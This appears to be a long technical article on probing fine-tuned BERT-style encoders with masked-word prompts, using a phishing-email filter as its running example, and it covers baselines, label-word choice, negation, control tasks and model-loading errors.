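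Adding the prefix "This message is a" to any email may raise the rank of every noun for a kind of message, including "scam", without helping to distinguish a scam from a reminder. A high rank for "scam" among 30,000 tokens is therefore weaker evidence than a high rank among "letter", "reminder", "joke" and "warning".

### Words copied from the input

Cao and colleagues also placed a retrieved paragraph before each question. In the 45.30% of cases where the paragraph contained the answer, precision rose from 34.83% to 64.13%. In the other cases, it fell from 25.37% to 23.26%. When they masked the answer wherever it occurred in the paragraphs, overall precision was 35.66%, compared with 41.44% when the answer was visible and 30.36% with no paragraph. Most of the remaining benefit came from paragraphs in which BERT could restore the hidden answer from the words around it.

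In a test of stored knowledge, both effects are leaks, because the answer should come from the model's weights. In a prefix probe, the email is supposed to supply the evidence, so the investigator hopes to see an inference from its wording, and only repetition of the label word is a problem. For example, if a real bank sends its customers a warning about a telephone scam, the notice is legitimate, but "scam" may well be the top prediction at the mask because the word is in the text.

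She can check for this by removing the label word and its close relatives from the emails and seeing whether the two classes still separate. She can also collect legitimate emails that mention scams. Irrelevant text can also change the result. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* notes that adding irrelevant statements to prompts sharply reduces BERT's accuracy, and *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) tested negation and misleading words, such as "Talk" in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]."

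### Subtracting a baseline

An investigator can remove the prompt's own effect on the prediction by running it with empty or neutral input and subtracting the result. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) used an early version of this correction in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* to study gender stereotypes in BERT. They divided the probability of "he" in "[MASK] is a programmer" by its probability at the first mask of "[MASK] is a [MASK]", and used the logarithm of the ratio as their score. Comparing the scores for "he" and "she" showed which pronoun was more strongly associated with "programmer" in BERT.

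Their score showed a statistically significant effect on all five standard tests of human-like associations, while a method based on the similarity of BERT's vectors showed no significant effect on any of them. This supports reading BERT through its predictions, but it doesn't show how much the baseline contributed, because the other method didn't use predictions.

For the phishing case, the corrected score is

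corrected(scam) = log P(scam | phrase, email) − log P(scam | phrase, neutral input)

In the invented example used earlier, the gap between the scores for "scam" and "letter" was 2.0 for the fraudulent email and −2.0 for the dinner invitation. Suppose the gap is −1.5 when the phrase has no email after it. Subtracting this baseline gives corrected gaps of 3.5 for the fraudulent email and −0.5 for the invitation. The phrase alone already produced most of the preference for "letter" seen with the invitation.

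The two emails are still 4.0 apart, however, because the correction moves the gap by the same amount for every email. An investigator needs the baseline when she reads the top word from a single email. If she only compares the gap between the same two words across many emails, the baseline does not change how well the emails separate.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found a case of this in language models that answer yes or no to whether an item is valid. The difference between a model's scores for the two answers did well at ranking valid items above invalid ones, but a constant offset pushed many answers to the wrong side of the threshold. Correcting only that offset raised accuracy from 50% to 81% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 85% to 94% in one with 8 billion. Across 90 combinations of prompt settings in five models, the offset largely determined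 the answers, while the ranking barely changed. The figures don't carry over to BERT because these models were not masked encoders, but a constant offset has the same effect on any score.

#### How well the correction works

In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) replaced the subject of each LAMA prompt with a mask and compared masked models' probabilities for the possible answers with a uniform distribution. Every type of prompt they tried had a clear bias, and trained prompts had the most. For a prompt about the religion of an unnamed subject, the smaller BERT gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%.

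Their correction subtracts vectors instead of scores. They take the state at the answer's mask when the prompt has the real subject, subtract the state from the same prompt without a subject, and pass the difference to the output embeddings. In BERT, they subtract after the head's dense layer, on the transformed state z. Since BERT's scores are linear in z, this is equivalent to subtracting scores, except that the per-token biases cancel only when the scores themselves are subtracted. With the correction, BERT's answer for the religion of Albanians changed from "Christian" to "Muslim", the answer in the test.

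Here is how the smaller BERT's accuracy changed, in percent:

| Prompt and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, WIKI-UNI | 20.0 | 24.2 |
| OptiPrompt, WIKI-UNI | 23.1 | 25.7 |
| Hand-written, LAMA | 37.1 | 32.4 |
| OptiPrompt, LAMA | 49.7 | 34.1 |

The correction raised accuracy on the balanced test, WIKI-UNI, but lowered it on LAMA, where common answers are often correct and where the trained prompts lost most of their lead. Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to the removal of lucky guesses. For the trained prompts, up to about 90% of the newly wrong answers were on questions where the prompt had favoured the correct word. When the researchers left out facts whose answers were among the 32 words the prompt favoured most, the correction also improved accuracy on LAMA, by up to 10.8 points. They found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B, a much larger next-token model, where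 accuracy with hand-written prompts rose from 27.5% to 31.9% on WIKI-UNI and fell from 51.9% to 48.4% on LAMA.

The explanation is plausible, but the subtraction penalises a favoured word even when the prediction is well supported. A corrected score measures how far the input moved the prediction rather than how probable the word is. That shift is more useful than the probability for finding out what the encoder represents about an email.

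#### What the correction leaves

The subtraction removes the advantage of common words and the phrase's usual effect on each word's score, at least as measured with the neutral input. It doesn't remove all of the phrase's influence, because the phrase and the email don't contribute separately to the score in BERT. Attention mixes them at every layer, and the head's GELU function is not linear. The phrase may raise the score for "scam" more when it precedes a long, formal email than when nothing follows it. Xu and colleagues say that masking the input may not be the best way to estimate the bias.

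The choice of neutral input therefore matters a great deal. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) averages over a set of inputs with no relevant meaning, which reduces the influence of any one of them. It then updates the masked model to make the label words equally probable on such inputs. A probe can use the same averaging, but updating the model would change the network under study. The investigator also has to decide what to subtract. Using an empty input removes the effect of the phrase, while using bland emails about meeting times also removes the effect common to almost any email.

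Subtracting the baseline removes none of the effect of copying, because the neutral input used to measure the baseline doesn't contain the label word. If the gap for the real bank's notice is 1.5 because the notice contains the word "scam", subtracting the baseline of −1.5 raises it to 3.0, close to the 3.5 for the actual fraud.

Even after the correction, a probability is not a trustworthy measure of confidence. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested 21 next-token models and 8 masked ones on factual questions with fixed sets of answers. Most were overconfident, especially the masked models. The most reliable confidence estimates took into account how much the answers changed when the researchers rephrased the statement. The investigator could use several phrases, such as "This email is a [MASK]." and "I have just received a [MASK].", correct each with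 its own baseline, and report how far the results agree.

### A baseline built into the measure

Kim, Khilnani and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction Probing*, made the baseline part of the definition of their measure. They wanted to know how much the hidden states of one word reveal about the other words in its sentence. For "Buddy chased the cat", the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the full sentence through the model and store the hidden state of "Buddy" after every layer.
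2. Run the sentence again with every word except "Buddy" masked. After each layer, replace the new state of "Buddy" with the stored one.
3. Read the probability of "chased" at its mask, and call it p.
4. Run a sequence of masks of the same length, without any information about positions, and read the probability of "chased" again. Call this q.

The result is the log odds ratio:

LOR = ln [ (p / (1 − p)) / (q / (1 − q)) ]

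For example, if p is 0.2 and q is 0.001, the log odds ratio is about 5.5. When both probabilities are small, this is almost the same as Kurita and colleagues' logarithm of p divided by q. The baseline q reflects the model's general preference for the word, so a common word such as "the" doesn't score higher just because it is common.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 sentences and three masked models. The stored states of a single word generally made the surrounding words easier to predict, especially those that were nearby or had a direct grammatical link to it. But BERT put the actual word among its top ten predictions only 22.1% of the time, and the other two models did so about 8% of the time. The states therefore seem to contain more information about the general character of the surrounding words than about exactly which words they are.

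The researchers also broke down the improvement over q and found that it came largely from the vectors for the word and its position at the input layer, before any attention. Knowing that the first word is "Buddy" already makes some continuations more likely. If the baseline leaves out both the word and its position, the improvement measured for the full hidden state includes this effect. An empty baseline has the same weakness in the phishing case, because words such as "password" and "account" may raise the score of "scam" by association, even if the encoder has not combined them into a representation of the email as fraudulent.

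### What the inserted phrase does to the email

In Kim and colleagues' method, the stored states come from the original sentence, which contains no masks or added phrases. A prefix probe, by contrast, changes the input. Putting "This message is a [MASK]." before an email adds six tokens, so every word of the email moves six places and receives a different position vector before the first layer. Putting the phrase after the email avoids this shift, but the email's words can still attend to the phrase. The phrase can also push the end of a long email out of the input, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens.

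The investigator can measure the disturbance by running the company's classifier on each email with and without the phrase. If adding the phrase lowers the probability of phishing from 0.97 to 0.60, the word predicted at the mask describes an input that the classifier scores quite differently from the original email. A small change suggests that the phrase causes little disturbance but doesn't prove it, because hidden states can change without affecting the classifier's output.

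To keep the phrase from altering the email's hidden states, she could adapt Kim and colleagues' replacement step. She would run the email alone, store its hidden states after every layer, and put them back at each layer when she runs the email with the phrase. The mask would then draw on the same states that the filter computes in normal use. This adaptation would need its own test, for example on the base model, where the predictions with and without the replacement should be similar.

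Fine-tuning the encoder creates another problem with the mask token. The company's training emails contain no mask tokens, so the mask's input vector gets no training signal, while the layers that process it change to suit the classification task. Nothing in the fine-tuning preserves what those layers do at a mask. This argument is based on how the training works and doesn't estimate how large the effect is, which presumably depends on how much the fine-tuning changed those layers.

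The neutral baseline must therefore be computed with the fine-tuned encoder, using the same borrowed head and the same phrase. Suppose fine-tuning shifted the hidden state at the mask so that "scam" gains 3 points over "letter" for every input, including an empty one. A baseline from the base model would not remove that shift, so the gap for the dinner invitation would rise from −0.5 to 2.5.

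## From a predicted word to a concept

Even after the investigator allows for the bias of her phrase, "scam" may still score higher for fraudulent emails than for legitimate ones. Learned associations between "scam" and words such as "password" could produce this result, and saying that the encoder has a concept of a scam is a stronger claim than saying it has learned these associations.

How much more is open to dispute, but four abilities go beyond a word association, and the investigator can test each of them with masked predictions:

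1. The same answer under rewording. "This email is a [MASK]." should pick out the same emails as "This message is a [MASK]."
2. A correct response to negation. With "This message is not a [MASK].", fraudulent emails should no longer favour "scam" over "reminder" more than legitimate ones do.
3. Generalisation to new instances. If she developed the probe on fake bank notices, it should also work on fake parcel notices.
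4. Separation from near neighbours. "Scam" should score higher for a fake bank warning than for the bank's real one.

Researchers have run tests of these kinds on BERT, mostly with facts and categories of nouns instead of emails.

### Rewording

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built ParaRel, a set of 328 phrasings for 38 relations. For example, a consistent model should fill in the same television network for "Homeland premiered on [MASK]" and "Homeland originally aired on [MASK]". They measured consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer per subject. For each fact, they checked whether the model's top answers agreed for every pair of phrasings, and counted matching answers as consistent even if they were wrong. They let the model choose only among words that are answers for that relation,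 which made the task easier.

The larger BERT was the most consistent of the seven models tested, giving the same answer in 61.1% of pairs of wordings. It answered 48.1% of the questions correctly in their standard wording, but only 29.5% correctly in every wording. Consistency also varied by relation, from 92% for capitals to 44% for owners.

High consistency is not enough by itself, since a model that always gave a relation's most common answer would be 100% consistent but only 23.1% correct. Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller BERT to give matching answers on three relations, which raised its consistency on 25 others from 58.2% to 64.0% and its accuracy slightly. When they left out the usual masked-word training, the model came close to always giving the most common answer, as consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%. So even when several phrases agree on "scam", the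 comparison with legitimate emails is still necessary.

The researchers also compared the last layer's hidden states at the mask and found that they clustered mostly by phrasing rather than by subject. Much of the difference between these states may therefore come from the phrasing.

Even a change from singular to plural can upset the predictions. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, studied hypernyms, which are words for a broader category, as "bird" is for "robin". An earlier test had used 18 nouns in sentences such as "A robin is a [MASK]", and BERT gets all 18 right if it has to choose among nine categories. Ravichander and colleagues extended the test to 576 nouns and asked about each one in the plural as well ("Robins are [MASK]"), with the categories in the plural too. They compared BERT's accuracy with that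 of word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, by picking the category with the nearest vector. The figures are percentages of the 576 nouns:

| Method | Singular | Plural | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full phrase | 67.5 | 44.1 | 36.6 |
| BERT, noun and mask only | 30.6 | 39.8 | 20.7 |
| word2vec | 60.6 | 54.7 | 43.8 |
| Always the most common category | 22.9 | 22.9 | 22.9 |

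Of the nouns that BERT got right in the singular, it got only about 54% right in the plural. For "car", it ranked "trees" above "vehicles". Of the nouns it missed in the singular, it got about 23% right in the plural, so the two abilities are somewhat related. But word2vec, which has no access to context, got both forms right more often than BERT did.

The second row of the table suggests that BERT's success in the singular depended on the phrase "is a". Adding it between the noun and the mask more than doubled BERT's accuracy, while adding "are" improved the plural by only about four points. BERT also did better, at 78.3%, on pairs that occur in Wikipedia in the form "[noun] is a [category]". Ravichander and colleagues suspect that BERT is good at retrieving statements it saw in training. But the Wikipedia pairs may be easier for other reasons, such as having more familiar nouns, so the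 evidence for memorisation is at most suggestive.

One of their results is more favorable to the prefix probe. In 186 sentences from Wikipedia, they masked the noun, as in "A [MASK] perches in its nest", so that BERT had to infer the category from the rest of the sentence. It was right 73.7% of the time. This is closer to the email case, where the text supplies the evidence. For these nouns, however, BERT got the singular, the plural and the sentence all right in only a third of cases.

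### Negation and distraction

For the second criterion, *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze) compared predictions on LAMA's prompts before and after inserting "not" or a similar word. On the largest group, about 20,000 facts, the larger BERT kept the same top word 45.0% of the time. It completed both "Birds can [MASK]" and "Birds cannot [MASK]" with "fly", at a slightly higher probability in the negated prompt.

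The top word did change in the other 55% of cases, sometimes sensibly. After "The capital of X is not", BERT predicted words such as "listed" and "known", which is how people do continue such sentences. But its ranking of the whole vocabulary changed little, with a correlation of about 0.85 between the versions with and without "not". Much of that correlation could come from their shared wording, so Kassner and Schütze also tested changing only the subject, for example from Einstein to Newton. This generally altered the ranking more than adding "not" did.

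To test whether BERT could learn negation, they then trained a BERT model from scratch on artificial sentences of the form "x is good" and "x is not bad", with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It completed about 90% of the training sentences correctly but only 20% of new ones. After they fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it labeled every new sentence correctly. A fine-tuned classifier can evidently make a distinction that doesn't show up in masked predictions, so failing a masked-prediction test of negation is weak evidence about the company's filter.

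Negation is an awkward test for the phishing probe. "This message is not a scam" is a false statement about a fraudulent email, but a fraudster might write exactly that at the top of one. An encoder trained to restore likely text may therefore well predict "scam" there.

Kassner and Schütze also tested how easily an irrelevant word can displace a correct answer. They took questions that the larger BERT had answered correctly and put one word and a question mark in front. For example, "Kiev? Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of [MASK]" changed the answer from Moscow to Kiev. In a group of 7,034 such questions, BERT lost 22.1% of its correct answers when the added word was random and 59.9% when it was a wrong answer that BERT had already ranked highly. The second loss was still 41.2% when 20 neutral sentences separated the word from the question. A model might therefore predict "reminder"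 at the mask for a fraudulent email that begins "This is a reminder", however suspicious the rest of the email is.

### New instances and near neighbours

Masked predictions are less suited to testing generalisation, because nobody knows exactly which facts were in BERT's pretraining data. Ravichander and colleagues instead trained a small network to decide, from the hidden states of two nouns, whether one names a category that includes the other. They made the wrong pairs difficult by choosing a category from the same broad group, such as animals. Accuracy was 92.8% when only the member was new to the network, but 58.5% when the category was new too, and guessing would give 50%. The network had learned to recognise members of particular categories, but hardly anything about the relation in general. A phishing probe could likewise do well on new bank frauds but badly on a kind of fraud that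 nobody used in developing it.

These experiments used BERT and other models of its generation, so their percentages may not hold for newer encoders. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) gives some reason to expect improvement. In that study, RoBERTa models (close relatives of BERT) were fine-tuned on a reasoning task, and their consistency under paraphrase rose steadily as pretraining text grew from one million tokens to about 30 billion.

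Evidence from ModernBERT-large, a masked encoder released in late 2024, is less encouraging. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to name the relation between two nouns from their hidden states, with no noun shared between training and test. They scored each relation from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score of the same classifier trained on random vectors. For ModernBERT, this left 0.23 for hypernyms, 0.12 for synonyms and 0.07 for antonyms. Llama 3.1 8B, about twenty times the size, reached only 0.25 for hypernyms. These scores come from trained classifiers, so they don't measure how ModernBERT would complete "Robins are [MASK]" or "Birds cannot [MASK]".

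### Choosing the label words

Whether a model passes any of these tests also depends on which words are candidates. On the 576 singular sentences, BERT ranked the expected category first for 67.5% of nouns when choosing from a list of nine candidates, but for only 23.1% when choosing from its whole vocabulary. Ravichander and colleagues examined 50 cases to see what went wrong with the open vocabulary. In 14% of them, BERT named a correct category that was missing from the list. In another 30% it gave something generic, such as "noun", and in 10% it repeated the question, as in "A yacht is a yacht". Using the whole vocabulary therefore marks some good answers wrong, while using a short list doesn't show when BERT ranked a word outside the list higher.

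A label word can also cover the wrong set of cases. "Spam" covers harmless advertising as well as fraud. "Warning" fits a genuine bank notice and a fake one equally well, so it can't serve as a label for either class.

Synonyms cause a different problem, because they compete for the same probability. Take two invented emails and eight candidate words, each a single token. The investigator has sorted the words into a fraud set and an ordinary set, and the head gives these probabilities at the mask:

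| Word | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|
| scam | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| fraud | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| hoax | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| trick | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Fraud set, total | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| reminder | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| notice | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| letter | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| bill | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary set, total | 0.33 | 0.20 |

"Scam" ranks first for email A, but the ordinary words together are almost twice as probable as the fraud words. For email B, "reminder" ranks first, but the fraud words have the higher total probability. Reading the top word therefore leads to the opposite conclusion from adding up each set for both emails.

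Adding up the probabilities of the words on a list usually makes more sense if the question is about a concept rather than a word, but a longer list gets a higher total simply because it has more words. Averaging corrects for length, but a few rare synonyms can lower the average. There is no single correct list for "fraud", so the investigator should choose one before looking at the results and report whether the conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the list.

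If the vocabulary breaks a label such as "phishing" into two pieces, the phrase needs two masks. The investigator can predict one piece, fill it in, predict the other and multiply the probabilities. But the product isn't comparable with the probability of "scam" at one mask, because the second mask already reveals that the answer has two tokens. Elazar and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only answers that were a single token in all their models' vocabularies. This keeps the comparison fair but limits the test to concepts that have a short, common name.

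### Learned label words

Researchers can learn label words from examples instead of choosing them by hand. Anelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Semantic Containment in MLMs* with PRONTO, a method for testing whether a masked encoder represents one thing as a kind or an instance of another. Its prompts are as short as "Paris [MASK] city". No word is obviously right for the gap, but the predictions might still differ between true pairs and false ones such as "Paris [MASK] region".

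The simplest version of PRONTO learns a weight λ between 0 and 1 for every token v in the vocabulary, and adds up the weighted probabilities:

score = Σ λ(v) · P(v at the mask)

A hand-made set of synonyms is the special case in which λ is 1 for words in the set and 0 for all others. Training raises the score for true pairs and lowers it for false ones. A penalty pushes most weights towards zero so that people can inspect the few that remain. In a variant of this method, only some of the tokens with the most weight made sense to the researchers.

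Anelli and colleagues took their pairs from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and tested only on false pairs that were close to true ones. With the smaller BERT and the bare prompt, the simple weighted sum was 47.0% accurate. Also adjusting each token's influence before the softmax raised this to 70.5%. A two-layer network that took all the head's scores as input reached 83.5%, and a similar network that took the mask's hidden state instead reached 77.8%.

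The reported precision and recall imply that about two-thirds of the test pairs were true, so always answering yes would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The interpretable version's accuracy of 70.5% is not much better, although it was right in 88% of the cases where it answered yes. The network clearly did better, but it has at least 30,000 weights for every unit in its first layer.

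PRONTO therefore has a drawback that grows with its accuracy. With a fixed label word, only the encoder and its head are trained. PRONTO also trains the mapping from words to labels, and the more freely that mapping can adapt to the examples, the more it is an ordinary classifier whose input is a list of word scores. Its success shows that the relation can be recovered from those scores, but the classifier may be partly responsible. Anelli and colleagues removed 80% of the test instances from the training data to see how much the mapping relied on them. With the larger RoBERTa and the bare prompt, the network's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 79.7%; with "is" added before the mask, it did not fall. The mapping therefore extends to new instances, but this test did not target new categories, where Ravichander and colleagues' classifier failed.

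### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a trained classifier can do by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the classifier on these labels. The labels had nothing to do with language, so the classifier had to memorise the label for each word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

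They tried it on parts of speech, with hidden states from ELMo, a predecessor of BERT. A linear classifier scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units left the accuracy almost unchanged and raised selectivity to 16.6.

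The random labels need to follow whatever shortcut the classifier might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would let it recover the right answer. States from earlier positions did so more often, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. One of the controls therefore gave all states at the same position the same random label. With emails, the likely shortcut is the sender or the template. If the investigator learns weights for her label words, she can give each template a random label, train again, and test on other emails from the same templates. A high score would mean that her mapping can identify templates and may have done so with the real labels too.

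The same check is useful even when she trains nothing. If she searches 30,000 tokens for the one that best separates 50 fraudulent emails from 50 legitimate ones, some token will probably do well by luck. She can repeat the search with random labels to see how well a token does by luck alone.

Other researchers dispute what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control task is unlike real language, where "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, and that the ideal model for such a task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompt-based probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. Using the control assumes that hidden states contain nothing that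 helps with random labels. But a state that clearly identifies its word makes the labels easy to memorise, so the ease of memorising depends on the encoder as much as on the probe. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust a high accuracy, but it does not prove that the encoder lacks the information.

### Whether associations are enough

Someone who trusts the prefix probe could reply that all these tests are too strict. Cao, Yamada and colleagues set out a view, which goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris, that the contexts in which a word occurs define its meaning. On this view, a network that learned from contexts alone could have only graded associations that vary with the context, and a rich enough web of them would be its concept of a scam. People's categories are graded too. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people regard a robin as a better example of a bird than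 a penguin. Ravichander and colleagues accept part of this reply. They distinguish using a language model as a tool from studying it as an agent with abilities of its own, and hold that only the second requires systematic knowledge.

Someone who considers a penguin a poor example of a bird still agrees that penguins are birds, whether the question is singular or plural. Unlike people's judgements, which vary with the animal, BERT's predictions varied with the grammar of the question. Cao, Yamada and colleagues also regard the poor results on synonyms as possible evidence against the idea that a word's contexts are enough to give its meaning.

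With this reply, the word "concept" also loses most of its appeal. If the encoder's concept of a scam is a set of associations tied to particular contexts, then "the filter recognises scams" applies only to one phrase, one list of words and the kinds of email she tested. That may be enough for a company sorting messages like the ones it already has, but it gives no reason to expect the same result when fraudsters change their wording.

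## Reading a fine-tuned encoder through its base model's head

The word "scam" could pass all of these tests on the company's filter even if the company's training contributed nothing to the result. The investigator reads the filter's hidden states with the base model's head, and those states also depend heavily on the base model.

### What the filter inherits

The borrowed head's weights all come from pretraining, and the body's hundred million or so weights started fine-tuning at their pretrained values. Only the classifier's 1,536 weights were trained from scratch, and this method does not use them.

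Fine-tuning often changes the encoder's body only slightly. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier research as showing that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has, and that tuned models' weights stay close to their pretrained values. If the base model already associated urgent requests for passwords with the word "scam", the fine-tuned filter probably still does.

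The embeddings are harder to handle, because BERT's head shares them with the input. If the company updates every parameter, training can change the embeddings too, so the base model and the filter may have different embeddings for "scam". Hugging Face's *ModernBERT*, the manual page for a newer encoder, lists the same sharing as the default. A program that builds a masked-token model around the filter's body may therefore combine the filter's embeddings with the base model's dense layer, although nobody trained the two together. The effect may be small, because a word's input embedding gets a training signal only from emails that contain the word. But the investigator should still use the same set of embeddings in the head for both models, because otherwise their predictions would come from different heads.

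### Loading errors

Some readings are misleading because the software has assembled the wrong network, regardless of what the encoder learned. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the Transformers library opens a saved model by creating a model with random weights and then replacing them with the saved ones. Any part whose weights are missing from the file keeps its random weights.

The filter's file contains a body and a classifier but no masked-token head. If the investigator opens it as a masked-token model, the head's dense layer will be random. The library's reporting code (Hugging Face, 2025) logs a warning that lists the missing weights as "newly initialized" and recommends training the model, but the program keeps running and the softmax still ranks real words. She may well ignore the warning, because it is normal when someone adds a classification head. Loading the model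 twice exposes the error unless the random seed is fixed, because a random head gives different words each time.

The opposite mistake is to read the base model while believing it is the filter. This can happen if she loads the base model to get a working head and then fails to replace its body. The replacement can fail simply because the weights' names don't match. In a post on Hugging Face's forum, *Loading pytorch_pretrained_bert models with transformers*, a user reports a warning that the library had not used weights whose names began with "module.", a prefix that a common tool for training on several processors adds. If she copies such weights onto a complete base model with the check on names switched off, the base model's body stays in place. The words will then look sensible, and the readings from "before" and "after" fine-tuning will agree exactly, which she could easily take as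 evidence that fine-tuning changed nothing.

A model can also lose its masked-token head when it is loaded. According to Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*, the library has a separate loading class for each task, and the general one returns only the body of a BERT model. A forum thread, *AutoModel with ClinicalBERT gives UNEXPECTED warning*, shows this happening with a version of BERT trained on clinical notes. The library listed eight weights as unexpected, including the masked-token head's dense layer and output matrix, and left them out. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants hidden states, but if they save that model and later reopen it for masked prediction, the head will be random.

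Borrowing a head from the wrong model is harder to detect, because models from the same family often have weights of the same sizes, and a head from one will then load into another without any warning. If the sizes differ, the library stops with an error by default. If the user overrides this, the library gives the mismatched weights new random values and lists them in its report.

If a tokenizer does not recognise the form of the mask token, it treats the token as ordinary text, and there is no masked position to read. Most examples on Hugging Face's ModernBERT page use BERT's form, `[MASK]`, but one uses RoBERTa's, `<mask>`.

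| Mistake | Effect on the reading | Warning from the library |
|---|---|---|
| No head in the file | Real words that change with each load | Missing weights |
| Base body left in place | Sensible words, identical to the base model's | None, or unused weights |
| Size check overridden | Words from a partly random network | Mismatched weights |
| Head from a related model | Words that may look plausible | None |
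| Wrong form of the mask | No mask position | None |

The library can return its lists of missing and unexpected weights on request, as the ClinicalBERT thread explains, and this is safer than watching for warnings. Two short tests can catch most other loading problems. The head should complete an easy sentence such as "Paris is the capital of [MASK]." when it is attached to the base model's body. The body she is reading, with the filter's classifier attached, should give the same probabilities as the filter in the company's mail system.

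### A worked example of an inherited direction

Even when everything is loaded correctly, the base model's head may show only what the base model had already learned. An invented example with two-number hidden states makes this easy to check by hand. The example leaves out the head's dense layer, GELU, normalisation and biases, so a word's score is the dot product of its embedding with the hidden state.

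The embedding of "scam" is (1, 0) and the embedding of "receipt" is (−1, 0). Before fine-tuning, a phishing email has the hidden state (2, 0) and an ordinary email has (−2, 0). After fine-tuning, the states are (2, 3) and (−2, −3). The classifier's weight vector is (0, 1), so its score is the second coordinate of the hidden state, and a positive score means phishing.

| Email and stage | Hidden state | "Scam" | "Receipt" | Classifier |
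|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, before | (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Phishing, after | (2, 3) | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| Ordinary, before | (−2, 0) | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary, after | (−2, −3) | −2 | 2 | −3 |

The base model's head gives the same word reading before and after fine-tuning. For the phishing email, the logit for "scam" is 4 higher than the logit for "receipt" both times, which makes "scam" about 55 times as probable. But the classifier's score rises from 0 to 3, which increases the probability of phishing from 50% to 95% under the logistic function.

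The classifier also doesn't use the first number in the state, which the predicted words depend on. Changing the phishing email's state from (2, 3) to (−2, 3) would replace "scam" with "receipt" as the top word, but the classifier would still give a 95% probability of phishing. Changing it to (2, −3) instead would leave "scam" as the top word but lower the probability to 5%.

So the base model associates this email with "scam", and the filter's hidden state contains information that separates the two emails. But the information that produces "scam" was there before fine-tuning, and the classifier does not use it. Fine-tuning added separate information about phishing in the second number, which does not affect either word's score. An investigator who compared only these two words' scores before and after fine-tuning could correctly conclude that fine-tuning had not produced the reading, but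 not that the filter had learned nothing.

The example is less contrived than it looks. With the standard loss for a two-way classifier, the gradient for the hidden state h is

∂loss/∂h = (p − y) w

where p is the predicted probability of phishing, y is 1 for phishing and 0 otherwise, and w is the classifier's weight vector. Training therefore pushes phishing emails along w and ordinary emails the opposite way. A new classifier starts with a random w, and in 768 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. The early pushes would hardly affect the gap between "scam" and "receipt". But training adjusts w as well, and moves it towards anything that already separates the classes, which here is the first number. A real classifier would therefore probably use some mixture of inherited and new information.

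A real head would also make the readings harder to interpret. Normalisation would rescale the state when the second number grew, so the gap between the two words might change even if the information behind it did not. BERT also has many other tokens. If "click" had the embedding (0, 1), its score for the phishing email would rise from 0 to 3 and it would replace "scam" as the top word. Comparing the whole vocabulary could therefore reveal a change that comparing two words misses.

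### BERT's head on a search encoder

In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test of reading a fine-tuned encoder through its base model's masked-token head. They studied DPR, a system that finds passages to answer questions. DPR has one encoder for questions and another for passages, both fine-tuned from BERT-base. Each encoder reduces a text to a single vector, taken from the classification position, and the dot product of two vectors measures how well a passage matches a question. Fine-tuning raises this product for correct pairs and lowers it for wrong ones, without using the masked-token head or any word prediction.

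Ram and colleagues passed these vectors through BERT's unchanged head, without a prompt or a mask. The top words were often easy to interpret. For "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", they included "justices" and the answer, "nine". The researchers had not assumed this would work, because fine-tuning had changed the body and pretraining had never trained the head to decode a vector for a whole text.

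To measure this, the researchers took questions from Natural Questions, the dataset on which DPR was trained, and paired each with a passage containing the answer. They looked for words that occur in both texts, ignoring words such as "the", and counted how many were among the head's top 20 predictions:

| Vector | BERT before DPR training | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 16% | 63% |
| Passage | 8% | 53% |

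Among the top 100 predictions, the figures for DPR were 78% and 69%. For 71% of the questions, the single top word appeared in both the question and the passage.

The passage encoder also seemed to favour words that people would use in a question. Ram and colleagues measured this with the mean reciprocal rank, which scores a word in first place as 100% and a word in tenth place as 10%. In DPR's passage vectors, the average was 3.0% for all passage words and 26.1% for those that also appeared in the question. The passage encoder doesn't see the question, so it must identify likely question words from the passage alone.

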